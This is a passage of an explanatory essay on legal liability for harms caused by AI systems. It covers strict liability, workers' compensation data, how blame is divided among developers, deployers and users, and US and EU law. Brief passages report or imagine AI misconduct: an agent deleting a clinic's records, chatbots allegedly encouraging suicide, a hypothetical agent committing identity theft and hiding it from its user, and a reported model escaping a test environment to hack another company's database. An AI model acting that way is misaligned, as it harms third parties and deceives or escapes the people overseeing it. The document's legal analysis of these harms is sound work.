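A hypothetical example shows when the extra safety is worth it. Suppose each user of a household robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $100,000 injury, an expected harm of $100. Under negligence, nobody can prove fault, so health insurance pays for everything, and administering that insurance costs 10 cents per dollar of injury. Strict liability makes the manufacturer spend another $5 per user on safety. But it adds a second layer of claims, which by Shavell's figure costs about a dollar for each dollar that reaches a victim.

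| Rule and result | Expected injuries | Extra safety spending | Cost of running health insurance | Cost of running the liability system | Total per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $100 | $0 | $10 | $0 | $110 |
| Strict liability, injuries fall by 40% | $60 | $5 | $6 | $60 | $131 |
| Strict liability, injuries fall by 60% | $40 | $5 | $4 | $40 | $89 |

Users are worse off even though injuries fall by 40% for only $5 per user, because lawyers and claims handling cost more than the entire gain. Strict liability costs each user 2.1H + $5, where H is the expected cost of the remaining injuries. This total is below $110 only if H is below $50, so injuries have to fall by more than half for users to benefit.

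The figures hold only if the liability insurer reimburses the health insurer, which then lowers its premiums. Otherwise users would pay for two full policies and might collect twice for one injury, an arrangement few people would choose. But the two kinds of insurance often overlap less than in the example. Priest observed that lost income and pain and suffering make up most tort damages, and health insurance pays for neither. There is also no overlap for people who have no health or disability insurance.

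The result also depends heavily on how claims are paid. If the liability system cost 30 cents per dollar rather than a full dollar, a drop in injuries of just over 25% would be enough. If an agency paid victims directly, in place of their health insurers, at a cost of 20 cents per dollar, the necessary drop would be about 12.5%. Logue's statute, with its fixed payments and no lawsuits, could therefore meet much of Geistfeld's objection, provided that it replaces the victim's own insurance rather than paying on top of it.

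Logue and Geistfeld agree that most victims already have insurance and that strict liability could reduce accidents, but they disagree about what the victims' insurance implies. Logue argues that it keeps consumers from demanding safer products, so the manufacturer has to bear the cost of injuries. Geistfeld argues that most victims will be compensated anyway, so a second source of compensation is justified only by the accidents it prevents. In the example, the answer depends on how far injuries would fall and how much the second layer of claims would cost, and nobody has yet measured either for AI products. Hanson and Logue left a related question open in 1990, concluding that only empirical evidence could show whether liability or first-party insurance spreads the risk of accidents better. They set aside the administrative costs of the different liability rules.

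Geistfeld's objection applies best to customers, because they pay for the liability cover through the price of the product and strangers don't. Hanson and Logue treated enterprise liability for injuries to bystanders as uncontroversial. They could reasonably leave the matter there, since bystanders received less than 14% of the money paid on large product claims in a 1985 industry study. Bystanders' share could be much larger for AI agents that act on other people's computers.

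### What happened in mines and factories

Workers' compensation, the longest test of enterprise liability so far, made employers pay much more for accidents. Before the new laws, the family of a worker killed on the job received about half a year of his earnings on average, counting the many families that received nothing. Afterwards nearly every family received something, and in most states the payments were worth between two and eight years of earnings. If employers respond to the cost of accidents, an increase this large should have had a visible effect.

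Death rates in coal mines were 28% higher under workers' compensation, according to studies the economist Price Fishback published in 1987 and 1992. He followed the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, as they changed their laws at different times, and controlled for mining regulations, coal prices, strikes, the use of cutting machines and the number of days the mines were open. Death rates were also 20% higher under employers' liability laws, an earlier reform that kept the fault requirement but removed some of the employers' defenses. That 20% increase meant one more death for every 965 men working an average year. Another researcher, Buffum, built a separate sample and found increases of 19% and 25%.

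Part of the rise may reflect better reporting, although a death in a mine was hard to hide. Fishback and Kantor think the main cause was how miners worked. Many worked in remote rooms underground and were paid by the ton, so a miner earned more if he loaded another car before propping the roof. Under negligence law, he knew he would probably get nothing if the roof fell on him, because the company could blame his carelessness. Workers' compensation removed that deterrent. It was cheaper for the company to pay for the extra deaths than to hire enough supervisors to check every room constantly.

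The opposite seems to have happened in factories. A 1976 study by Chelius used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that both kinds of law reduced deaths from machinery. Buffum reanalyzed the same data and, under some specifications, found smaller reductions that were not statistically distinguishable from zero. He also found that railroad accidents fell after a 1906 federal law limited employers' defenses. Factories may have differed from mines because a foreman could see sixty factory hands in two hours but would have needed a day to visit sixty miners, and because a guard over a blade protects even careless workers.

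In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989), Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that without workers' compensation, the job fatality rate across the American workforce would be over 20% higher. They combined a 1982 national survey of households with new federal data on deaths at work, and examined how fatality rates and wages varied with workers' compensation benefits. They also found that the premiums employers pay are much higher than the system's net cost to them, mainly because workers accept lower wages in exchange for better benefits.

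These results conflict less than they appear to. Fishback observed mines before and after a change in the law, in an industry where workers could prevent many fatal accidents far more easily than employers could. Moore and Viscusi studied a whole economy, where most workplaces are more like factories than coal mines. Their figure is also less certain because nearly all American workers had coverage by 1982, so they had to extrapolate from differences in benefit levels to a world with no benefits.

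Deaths and nonfatal injuries can also move in opposite directions. Most modern studies find that more generous benefits go with more nonfatal injuries, though some of the increase probably comes from workers reporting injuries they would once have ignored. How insurers set premiums also matters. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, using data on 25 manufacturing industries, found that higher benefits raised injury rates less in larger firms, whose premiums follow their own accident records more closely.

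Employers can also cut their premiums without preventing any accidents. In *The Wages of Irregular Tasks*, Makowsky and Bacon (2023) looked at federal accident investigations and found workers doing dangerous tasks outside their official duties. When legislators raised benefits, which made insurance more expensive, the extra pay for the risk of death in such tasks also rose. Makowsky and Bacon take this as evidence that many firms classify workers under jobs safer than the ones they actually do. A deployer could do something similar by telling its insurer that an AI agent only drafts emails when it also makes payments.

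Some accidents with AI products resemble those in the factory, and others resemble those in the mine. The passenger in a car without a steering wheel can do nothing to prevent a crash, while the manufacturer can retrain the whole fleet. Someone who lets a household robot work unsupervised near a hot stove, because watching it would take up the evening, is more like the miner who didn't put up roof props. Logue's first condition is meant to separate such cases, and it would probably have excluded roof falls from a compensation scheme.

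But the miners differed from today's consumers in a way that matters for Logue's second condition. Fishback and Kantor examined working-class households surveyed around 1918 and found that only about 10% were buying accident insurance. An injured miner under the old law therefore bore most of the loss himself, which gave him a strong reason to be careful, and workers' compensation took much of that reason away. Most AI users already have health insurance, so compensation from the developer would remove a smaller incentive, and carelessness should increase less than it did in the mines.

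## Dividing liability between developer, deployer and user

An AI accident often involves more than one business, so a rule that makes "the business" pay must specify which one. When the retailer's agent wiped the clinic's records, the developer had trained the model, the retailer had deployed it, and someone at the retailer may have typed a careless instruction. Under the old maxim, whoever gained most would pay, which is probably the developer, but another party may be able to prevent the harm more cheaply.

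### The cheapest precaution

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent the accident at the lowest cost, regardless of who was at fault or who made money.

Suppose each retailer's agent does an average of $2,000 of harm to strangers. The developer could prevent this by building a check into the model for $1 million, or each retailer could prevent it by restricting its agent's access for $500. If 10,000 retailers use the agent, the developer's check costs $100 per retailer, so the developer should bear the loss. If only 1,000 use it, the check costs $1,000 per retailer, so the retailers should bear the loss, even if the developer earns far more than any of them.

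Often several parties can each reduce the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if any of them faces no liability, that party may invest too little in doing so. For example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step may be liable, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

Under Coase's 1960 argument, putting the loss on the wrong party may do little damage. Suppose the law makes the 10,000 retailers liable, although the developer has the cheaper precaution. Each retailer would rather pay the developer $200 for the check than spend $500 restricting its agent, so the developer builds the check at a profit. If the developer is liable and only 1,000 retailers use the agent, it can pay each of them $600 to restrict access, which costs it less than building the check. When bargaining is cheap, the parties will find the cheaper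 precaution whoever is liable, and the law only determines who pays whom.

In 1972, Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed proposed that when nobody knows who the cheapest cost avoider is, the loss should fall on the party that can most easily bargain with the others. A developer already has a contract with every retailer that uses its agent, which is a modest argument for placing the loss on the developer first.

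This does little to protect the clinic. It has no contract with either company and doesn't know it is at risk until its records are gone. It would also need thousands of other strangers to help pay for the check. Calabresi's test doesn't guarantee the clinic compensation either, because the victim may be the cheapest cost avoider. If a spare copy of the records costs $20, the test could leave the loss with the clinic. Strangers are protected only if the law makes someone in the supply chain pay them. The companies can then bargain over which of them bears the cost.

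### When the buyer can't see how safe the model is

Bargaining also breaks down when buyers can't see what they are paying for. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) formally models this problem. A developer sells an AI system to an expert, such as a doctor deciding whether to operate. The developer chooses how much to spend on reliability and then sets a price. The expert sees the price but not the spending. If she buys the system, she gets a recommendation and can pay to check it. She then chooses between a safe option and a risky one that might harm the patient. A reliable recommendation is always right, while a hallucination, a plausible answer based on false information, is right by chance half the time.

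If the medical expert using the system is liable, she checks it and chooses treatments as she should, because she pays for any harm. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, since the expert can't see the improvement and won't pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it spends money on reliability to reduce the damages it expects to pay. But the expert may then be careless, because the developer pays for mistakes she makes by following the system's advice. Her only remaining reasons to be careful are concern for her reputation and for her patients.

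The table uses the numbers behind one of the paper's graphs and treats the amounts as thousands of dollars. The risky option earns the expert $4,000 but has a 30% chance of going wrong. If it does, it causes $20,000 of harm to the patient and $4,000 of damage to the expert's reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The dollar amounts in the table are the developer and expert's combined gain after paying for all the harm.

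| Reliability before the developer spends anything | Expert liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Expert checks: $200 | No sale: $0 |
| 50% | Expert checks: $1,120 | Reliability rises to 63%, no checks: $990 |
| 70% | Expert checks: $1,740 | Reliability rises to 80%, no checks: $1,780 |
| 90% | No checks: $2,360 | Reliability rises to 98%, no checks: $2,600 |

With these numbers, charging the developer becomes the better rule once the technology is about 65% reliable. Below that, the expert's checks are worth more than the developer's improvements. A liable expert would keep checking until reliability reached about 89%, so between those two levels it is better to charge the developer even though charging the expert would lead her to check. More generally, De Chiara and colleagues find that for high-risk decisions like this one, charging the expert can be better only if it leads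 her to check, and only over a middle range of reliability.

Another option is to make the developer pay only if the expert has checked the AI's output. This preserves the expert's reason to check, but she may do it just to escape liability, and the rule works only if a court can verify that she checked. Better human checking can also make the AI less reliable, because a liable developer may count on the expert to catch the AI's mistakes.

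The result holds only if the expert cannot see what the developer spends. If she could, she would pay more for a more reliable system, and making her alone liable would lead her to check, and the developer to invest, the right amount. Real buyers can see some of this spending. The model also covers only a single sale, so it leaves out the reputation a developer could build over several years.

Tsoy assumes, by contrast, that the competing companies which buy access and bear the cost of accidents know how safe the model is. After the developer has done its safety training and agreed on fees with them, each company can add training of its own. A safer system cuts a company's costs and helps it take business from its rivals, so the companies generally do more safety training than would maximize their industry's combined profit. The developer may do too little because it has to share the gain.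 If a dollar of its safety work is worth $1.50 to the companies and bargaining gives the developer half of that, the developer would get back only 75 cents, so it doesn't spend the dollar.

In one variation of Tsoy's model, the developer is liable for accidents instead. It recovers the cost through higher fees, and its safety investment doesn't change. Coase would predict this when everyone can see the product and bargain over it, but it also means that shifting liability doesn't fix the developer's underinvestment. Comparing the two models suggests that the choice between developer and deployer matters most when deployers can't judge what they are buying. In Tsoy's model, harm to strangers affects the companies' decisions only if it has consequences for them, such as a penalty or lost reputation.

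### A deployer that fine-tunes badly

Many deployers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a copy of a developer's model and carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, so that a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to expect the university to be careless.

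The university does look like the cheapest cost avoider, because it chose the data and could have tested the result. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes might stop supplying models for such work. The developer would also struggle to insure against those mistakes, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses. American courts have had similar worries about component makers. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to make the manufacturer of a sound component pay for harm from another company's product, partly because it doubted that anyone could insure against the unknown hazards of every such product.

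The argument for holding the developer liable is stronger if fine-tuning happens on its own servers, where it can spot dangerous training data and refuse the job. The developer may also know much better than its customers how easily further training can undo a model's safeguards. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and to pay for it. These criteria can conflict, since a small startup may control the fine-tuning but have too little money to compensate victims.

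Sometimes a deployer removes the information that a safeguard needs. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that receives a prompt about a school shooting, followed by searches for a map of a particular high school and for local gun stores. The deployer has cut the chatbot's memory between turns, so it handles each request in isolation. The paper would shift responsibility from the model's developer to this deployer.

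However, putting safety demands only on deployers can make developers do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this for minimum safety standards. Suppose each point of safety adds $4 million in revenue, which a developer and a deployer share equally, and raising safety by x points costs whoever does it x² million dollars. With no standard, each adds one point and the product reaches 2. If a regulator then requires the deployer to bring the product to 1.8, the developer can stop its safety work, because the deployer has to make up the difference. The developer's profit rises from $3 million to $3.6 million, while the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

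A negligence standard might have a similar effect if it applied only to deployers and courts set it too low. This effect may not be common, since it does not occur in Tsoy's model, which includes competition between deployers. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both developers and deployers can avoid it.

### A user who means harm

Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, argues that manufacturers should usually pay when people misuse their products. He starts with an aircraft that had identical, adjacent levers for the flaps and landing gear. Pilots kept retracting the wheels as they landed, until someone put a small rubber wheel on one lever. Wentworth extends the point to deliberate misuse, arguing that if millions of people can use a product, some will certainly abuse it, and only the designer can do much about the total amount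 of abuse.

One commenter on Wentworth's post replied that malice is different from error, because users can refrain from a crime at no expense, while a developer has to defend against someone who adapts to each new safeguard. On that view, the malicious user is the cheapest cost avoider.

But Calabresi's test works only for parties that respond to financial incentives, as Logue's version makes explicit. A user with $20,000 who plans a $10 million cyberattack can lose at most $20,000 in damages, and expects to lose less if he thinks nobody will catch him. Erdil (2024), in *Liability regimes for AI*, treats such judgment-proof users as a central reason to consider liability further up the supply chain. He would still leave liability for small harms with the individuals who cause them.

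Wentworth used the same logic to answer the commenter, saying the developer would pay the victim and could then sue the user to recover the money. Users would end up paying for small harms, and the developer would cover whatever they couldn't afford. This would give the developer a reason to know its customers, but it could also leave it with an enormous bill. Other commenters argued over whether the same rule would have bankrupted Boeing after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

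Ramakrishnan objects that developers who were liable for users' misuse would remove useful abilities from their models. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet. If the developer had to pay for the theft, it would have a reason to make the model a worse teacher for everyone. The developer might also stop the model from telling people the safe dose of a common medicine because a few would use the answer to harm themselves.

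But he does not want to give developers immunity. Under negligence, a developer might have to pay if it skipped readily available monitoring that would have caught the misuse. It could also be liable if it stored a dangerous model so carelessly that an employee stole it. Florida's highest court has recognized a similar duty for those who hold anthrax. The developer is clearly the cheapest cost avoider for theft, because nobody else can guard its servers.

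The venture capital firm a16z invests in startups and so has a financial interest in keeping developers' liability low. Its *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* proposes a presumption that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce. A victim could overcome the presumption if responsibility clearly lay with the developer, for example because it had designed the product to do wrong. The firm accepts that developers are better placed than users to change a model's design, but argues that the changes would often be too broad and make the product much less useful. Ramakrishnan, who doesn't have a16z's financial stake, shares this concern. But if courts applied the exception only to products designed to do wrong, a merely careless developer would have little reason to improve.

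a16z also wants each defendant to pay only its own share of the fault, a rule known as several liability. Suppose a court puts 90% of the fault for a $10 million loss on a penniless user and 10% on the developer. The victim would then collect $1 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the full $10 million from the developer. The firm argues that startups can't absorb judgments for harm they only partly caused. Its rule avoids that by leaving $9 million of the loss with someone who did nothing wrong.

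### Open weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, it gives up both powers because anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers can't monitor these copies, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to its source. Malicious users can also strip out the safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that releasing weights can't be undone and that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open model to do harm.

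The principle that whoever profits should bear the loss gives no reason to hold a developer liable if it earns nothing from a download. The French theory of *risque créé* would still justify liability, because the developer created the risk. Setting the right incentive is harder, because a developer that gives its model away can't pass the cost of liability on to users. If a model does an average of $3 of harm per user, a developer that charges for access can add $3 to its price. One that gives away a million copies would owe $3 million, and might reasonably decide not to publish the model.

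The case for holding the developer liable anyway is that it makes the last decision anyone can control. Before release, it can test the model with the safeguards removed, give it only to trusted researchers at first, or keep the most dangerous version private. After release, the person who misuses the model may be impossible to find. In a statement to the US Senate, the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, recommended strict liability for malicious use of open weights, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*.

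Opponents point out that published weights also let outside researchers study how a model works and reduce a few large companies' control over the technology. a16z argues that liability for misuse would discourage open releases. Another commenter on Wentworth's post compares a model to steel, which other people use to build products, and thinks it would be absurd to make steel companies insure against harm from their customers' products.

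A possible compromise is to hold the developer liable only for the harm its release adds. If an attacker could have done the same damage with a model that was already available, the new one made little difference. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up. Ten releases that each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by half a percentage point would together raise it by about five points, although each looks harmless by itself. The victim would also have to prove which model the attacker used and what the attacker could have done without it.

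Companies that run open models for paying customers may restore some of the control that developers lose when they release those models. These hosts can monitor their customers much as a closed developer would, and they have revenue to pay for harms. Making them liable would give them a reason to screen customers, but it would do nothing about people who run the models on their own machines.

### Caps and indemnities

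When a court holds one company liable, a contract may shift the loss to another. A liability cap limits how much one party can owe the other, and an indemnity commits one party to cover the other's losses.

Suppose the clinic's lost records cost it $1 million. The retailer pays $50,000 a year for the agent, and its contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If the clinic sues the retailer and wins, the retailer can recover only $50,000 from the developer and bears the other $950,000. The clinic could sue the developer instead, and the cap would not limit its claim because the clinic never agreed to the contract. But if the retailer had promised to indemnify the developer, the developer could recover the damages from the retailer, up to what the retailer could pay. If the retailer had only $300,000 and its insurance excluded AI losses, the developer would bear the other $700,000.

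Contracts can put the loss on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, if both sides understand the risk and negotiate. A retailer that alone controls what its AI agent can delete should perhaps bear most of the cost. But many customers accept standard terms. A commenter on Wentworth's post predicted that providers allowed to contract out of liability would make every customer waive it, and would refuse to negotiate because it wouldn't be worth their time. Legislators can forbid such waivers. De Chiara and colleagues cite the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers AI systems, as a law that stops companies from using contracts to limit their product liability.

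Indemnities can also move the loss toward the developer. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI software had generated. Customers can see this promise even though they can't see how carefully Microsoft avoids infringement. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to investing more in prevention. The copyright owner isn't a party to this contract and keeps the same legal claim, but has a better chance of being paid.

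## What the law now makes AI developers pay for

Contracts can move a loss from one company to another only if the victim has a claim against one of them. In late 2026, whether a victim has a claim depends heavily on the kind of harm. Copyright owners have won a $1.5 billion settlement from one developer, but the clinic that lost its appointment records to somebody else's AI agent might have no claim against the agent's developer in either the United States or Europe.

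### Counting harms and lawsuits

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total harm AI does, so the share that developers pay for is unknown. Even counts of incidents vary by source. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 109 new entries in a public database of AI harms between February and April 2026, and the AI Incident Database (2026) lists another 148 added over the next three months. The OECD's monitor, which is based on news reports, lists about 16,358 incidents and hazards. One of its entries is a warning by economists about job losses, which no court would treat as an injury.

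*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes (fake images, voices or videos of real people) and copyright claims stand out, while businesses that merely deploy AI barely appear. The ratio of lawsuits to incidents, about one to three, is not the share of incidents that lead to a lawsuit, because a copyright suit over training data can be filed without an incident and one incident can produce several suits.

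The subjects of the lawsuits are more informative than their number. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions about AI with roughly 990 recorded incidents.

| Kind of harm | Share of incidents | Share of court opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property, or the nearest equivalent | 0.2% | 28.8% |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| Failures and limitations of AI systems | 26.4% | No clear counterpart |
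| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 8.5% | No clear counterpart |

System failures, the kind of harm that more testing would be most likely to prevent, make up a quarter of the incidents but hardly appear in the federal opinions. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of categories don't match exactly. Federal opinions also leave out claims that settle early and cases in state courts, including many of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

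Copyright cases also account for most of the money that has been made public. Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders ability to address them* (2025) reports that the insurance startup Testudo put the median payment in settled AI lawsuits at $4 million. Anthropic's 2025 settlement, which EconoFact calls the largest copyright settlement in history, was 375 times that amount. A settlement that large gives a developer a strong reason to buy the books it trains on, but no reason to make its agents request permission before deleting anything.

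US lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to research by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, reported in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The starting number was presumably small, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. *Gallagher Re*, a summary of the same research, adds that liability typically falls on deployers, whose contracts cap what they can recover from the developer.

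That is hard to reconcile with the study Sellers describes, in which deployers barely appear. One possible explanation is that claims against deployers are often small. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* mentions that Air Canada had to honor a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised to a passenger, and statistics rarely include disputes of that kind. Google, by contrast, both builds and deploys the AI that summarizes its search results. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company, is suing Google over a summary that falsely named it as a defendant in a lawsuit and drove away a customer.

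### Lawsuits over deaths

The first important American ruling on a chatbot death came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024, following months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether the law would provide a remedy.

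The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for complaints about ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech that the First Amendment protects. The opposite ruling on either point would have made it much harder to sue.

Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with four related suits, before a jury heard it. A trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, victims will usually have to prove negligence.

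Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their teenage son to kill himself. According to their complaint, OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. They also allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on mental health, and that Raine already had a mental illness.

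Seven more suits followed on one day that November. In December, the estate of a woman killed by her son sued, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. The claims now also involve medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who say the chatbot drew up a schedule for their daughter to stop taking the medicine that was keeping her alive.

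Most of these plaintiffs are users or their families. A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University matters more for third parties. In it, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts generally accept that argument, developers will owe little to people whom their users attack.

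In late 2026, families suing OpenAI over deaths still did not know whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

### American statutes and bills

California nearly adopted a much tougher law, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $100 million if the computing cost $1 billion, with higher penalties for later violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerous their uses were.

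A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that the law caps penalties at $1 million, even in connection with an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The maximum fine alone gives developers very little financial reason to prevent accidents. If every accident in the earlier table led to that fine and nothing else, spending $5 million to cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1% would save the developer $10,000 in expected fines. But developers are fined for failing to publish or report required information, or for ignoring their own plans, and victims can still sue for their losses. Schwarcz and Wolff welcome the shift toward reporting because they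 think regulators need data on incidents more than they need larger penalties.

California also passed two narrower laws in 2025 that help victims. One stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, although they can still dispute causation. The other lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots for certain injuries. A 2026 Florida bill proposed giving minors and their guardians a similar right to sue, for up to $10,000 per violation.

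Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that goes further. He imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. To do this, the agent steals people's identities with fraudulent emails and hides the theft from the user. To make the developer pay under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution it should have taken. Under the bill, they would have to show only that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

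Some proposals in Congress would add to AI developers' legal obligations, while another would limit their liability. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue developers, based on product liability. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission. It would also override some state law. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over errors made by professionals, such as doctors, who use their models, provided the developers publish enough about how the models work. In De Chiara and colleagues' model of hallucinations, this amounts to making the expert liable, which works well only if she can judge the system's reliability or checks its output. The disclosure requirement would help her judge its reliability.

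### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly includes software and AI systems, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A model's developer can be liable even when another company builds the model into its own product, because the maker of a defective component is liable as well.

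A victim must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Three rules make this easier to prove.

- If the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.
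- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once there is a defect, the court also presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically produces.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

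The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In most countries it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That defense could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. But showing that the developer itself was unaware of the problem isn't enough.

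The directive covers a narrower range of harms. People can recover for death and physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. Someone could therefore have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but the clinic could not claim for its records, because they are professional data and only natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial losses. For the harms it does cover, it is more generous than the earlier rules, because it abolishes the €500 minimum for property claims and the option for countries to cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products.

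The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps. It covered claims based on fault under national law, such as a suit by a job applicant whom a hiring system had unfairly rejected. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Governments and industry groups had questioned whether Europe needed it on top of the new product rules and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. These claims now depend on each country's own law.

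### Proving that a developer was careless

Most American claims will have to rely on negligence for now. Ramakrishnan thinks that is broadly the right rule, partly because negligence covers more than product liability, which generally applies to things that a company sells or distributes. A model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. Negligence covers that kind of accident, as well as the theft of a poorly guarded model.

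Ramakrishnan argues that negligence lets courts consider a model's benefits to people who don't pay for it. Shavell and Weil prefer to combine strict liability with a subsidy for those benefits. He replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from disabling a useful ability that a few people might abuse, because the developer would still have to pay for the abuse.

Weil predicts that negligence courts won't ask whether a developer should have built a system at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. If he is right, a court could find negligence in the earlier example of the careful developer that made $2 million from a release expected to cost strangers $3 million, although the court would have to know both figures. Ramakrishnan also found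 no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior. But the first cases mostly concern chatbots and vulnerable users, a fairly familiar danger, and developers may be more tempted to make that argument when the behavior is new.

He concedes that negligence law has two serious gaps. It usually covers injuries to people and property, but covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, nobody may be liable. The clinic might face the same problem if a court treated its lost records as a financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

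The second gap concerns evidence. A victim may not be able to afford the investigation needed to show what a developer did wrong. Expert witnesses are also scarce, because many people who understand these models work or used to work for the developers, and may still own shares in them. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a victim who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could then find for the victim, but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

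The idea builds on an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He did not have to explain how it fell, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless.

With AI, much depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests counting conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or that violates clear expectations of safety. A chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself meets both descriptions. An agent that wipes the clinic's records because it is mistaken about where it is working probably meets only the second, since a human who made the same mistake would not have intended harm.

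Both the doctrine and the Rhode Island bill could apply when an agent does something a human would be legally responsible for. That is nearly enough to make the developer pay under the bill, but under the doctrine the developer can still persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. The practical difference would be small if juries rarely accepted that defense. It would be larger for a developer with an excellent testing record, which might avoid paying under the doctrine but would still owe damages under the bill.

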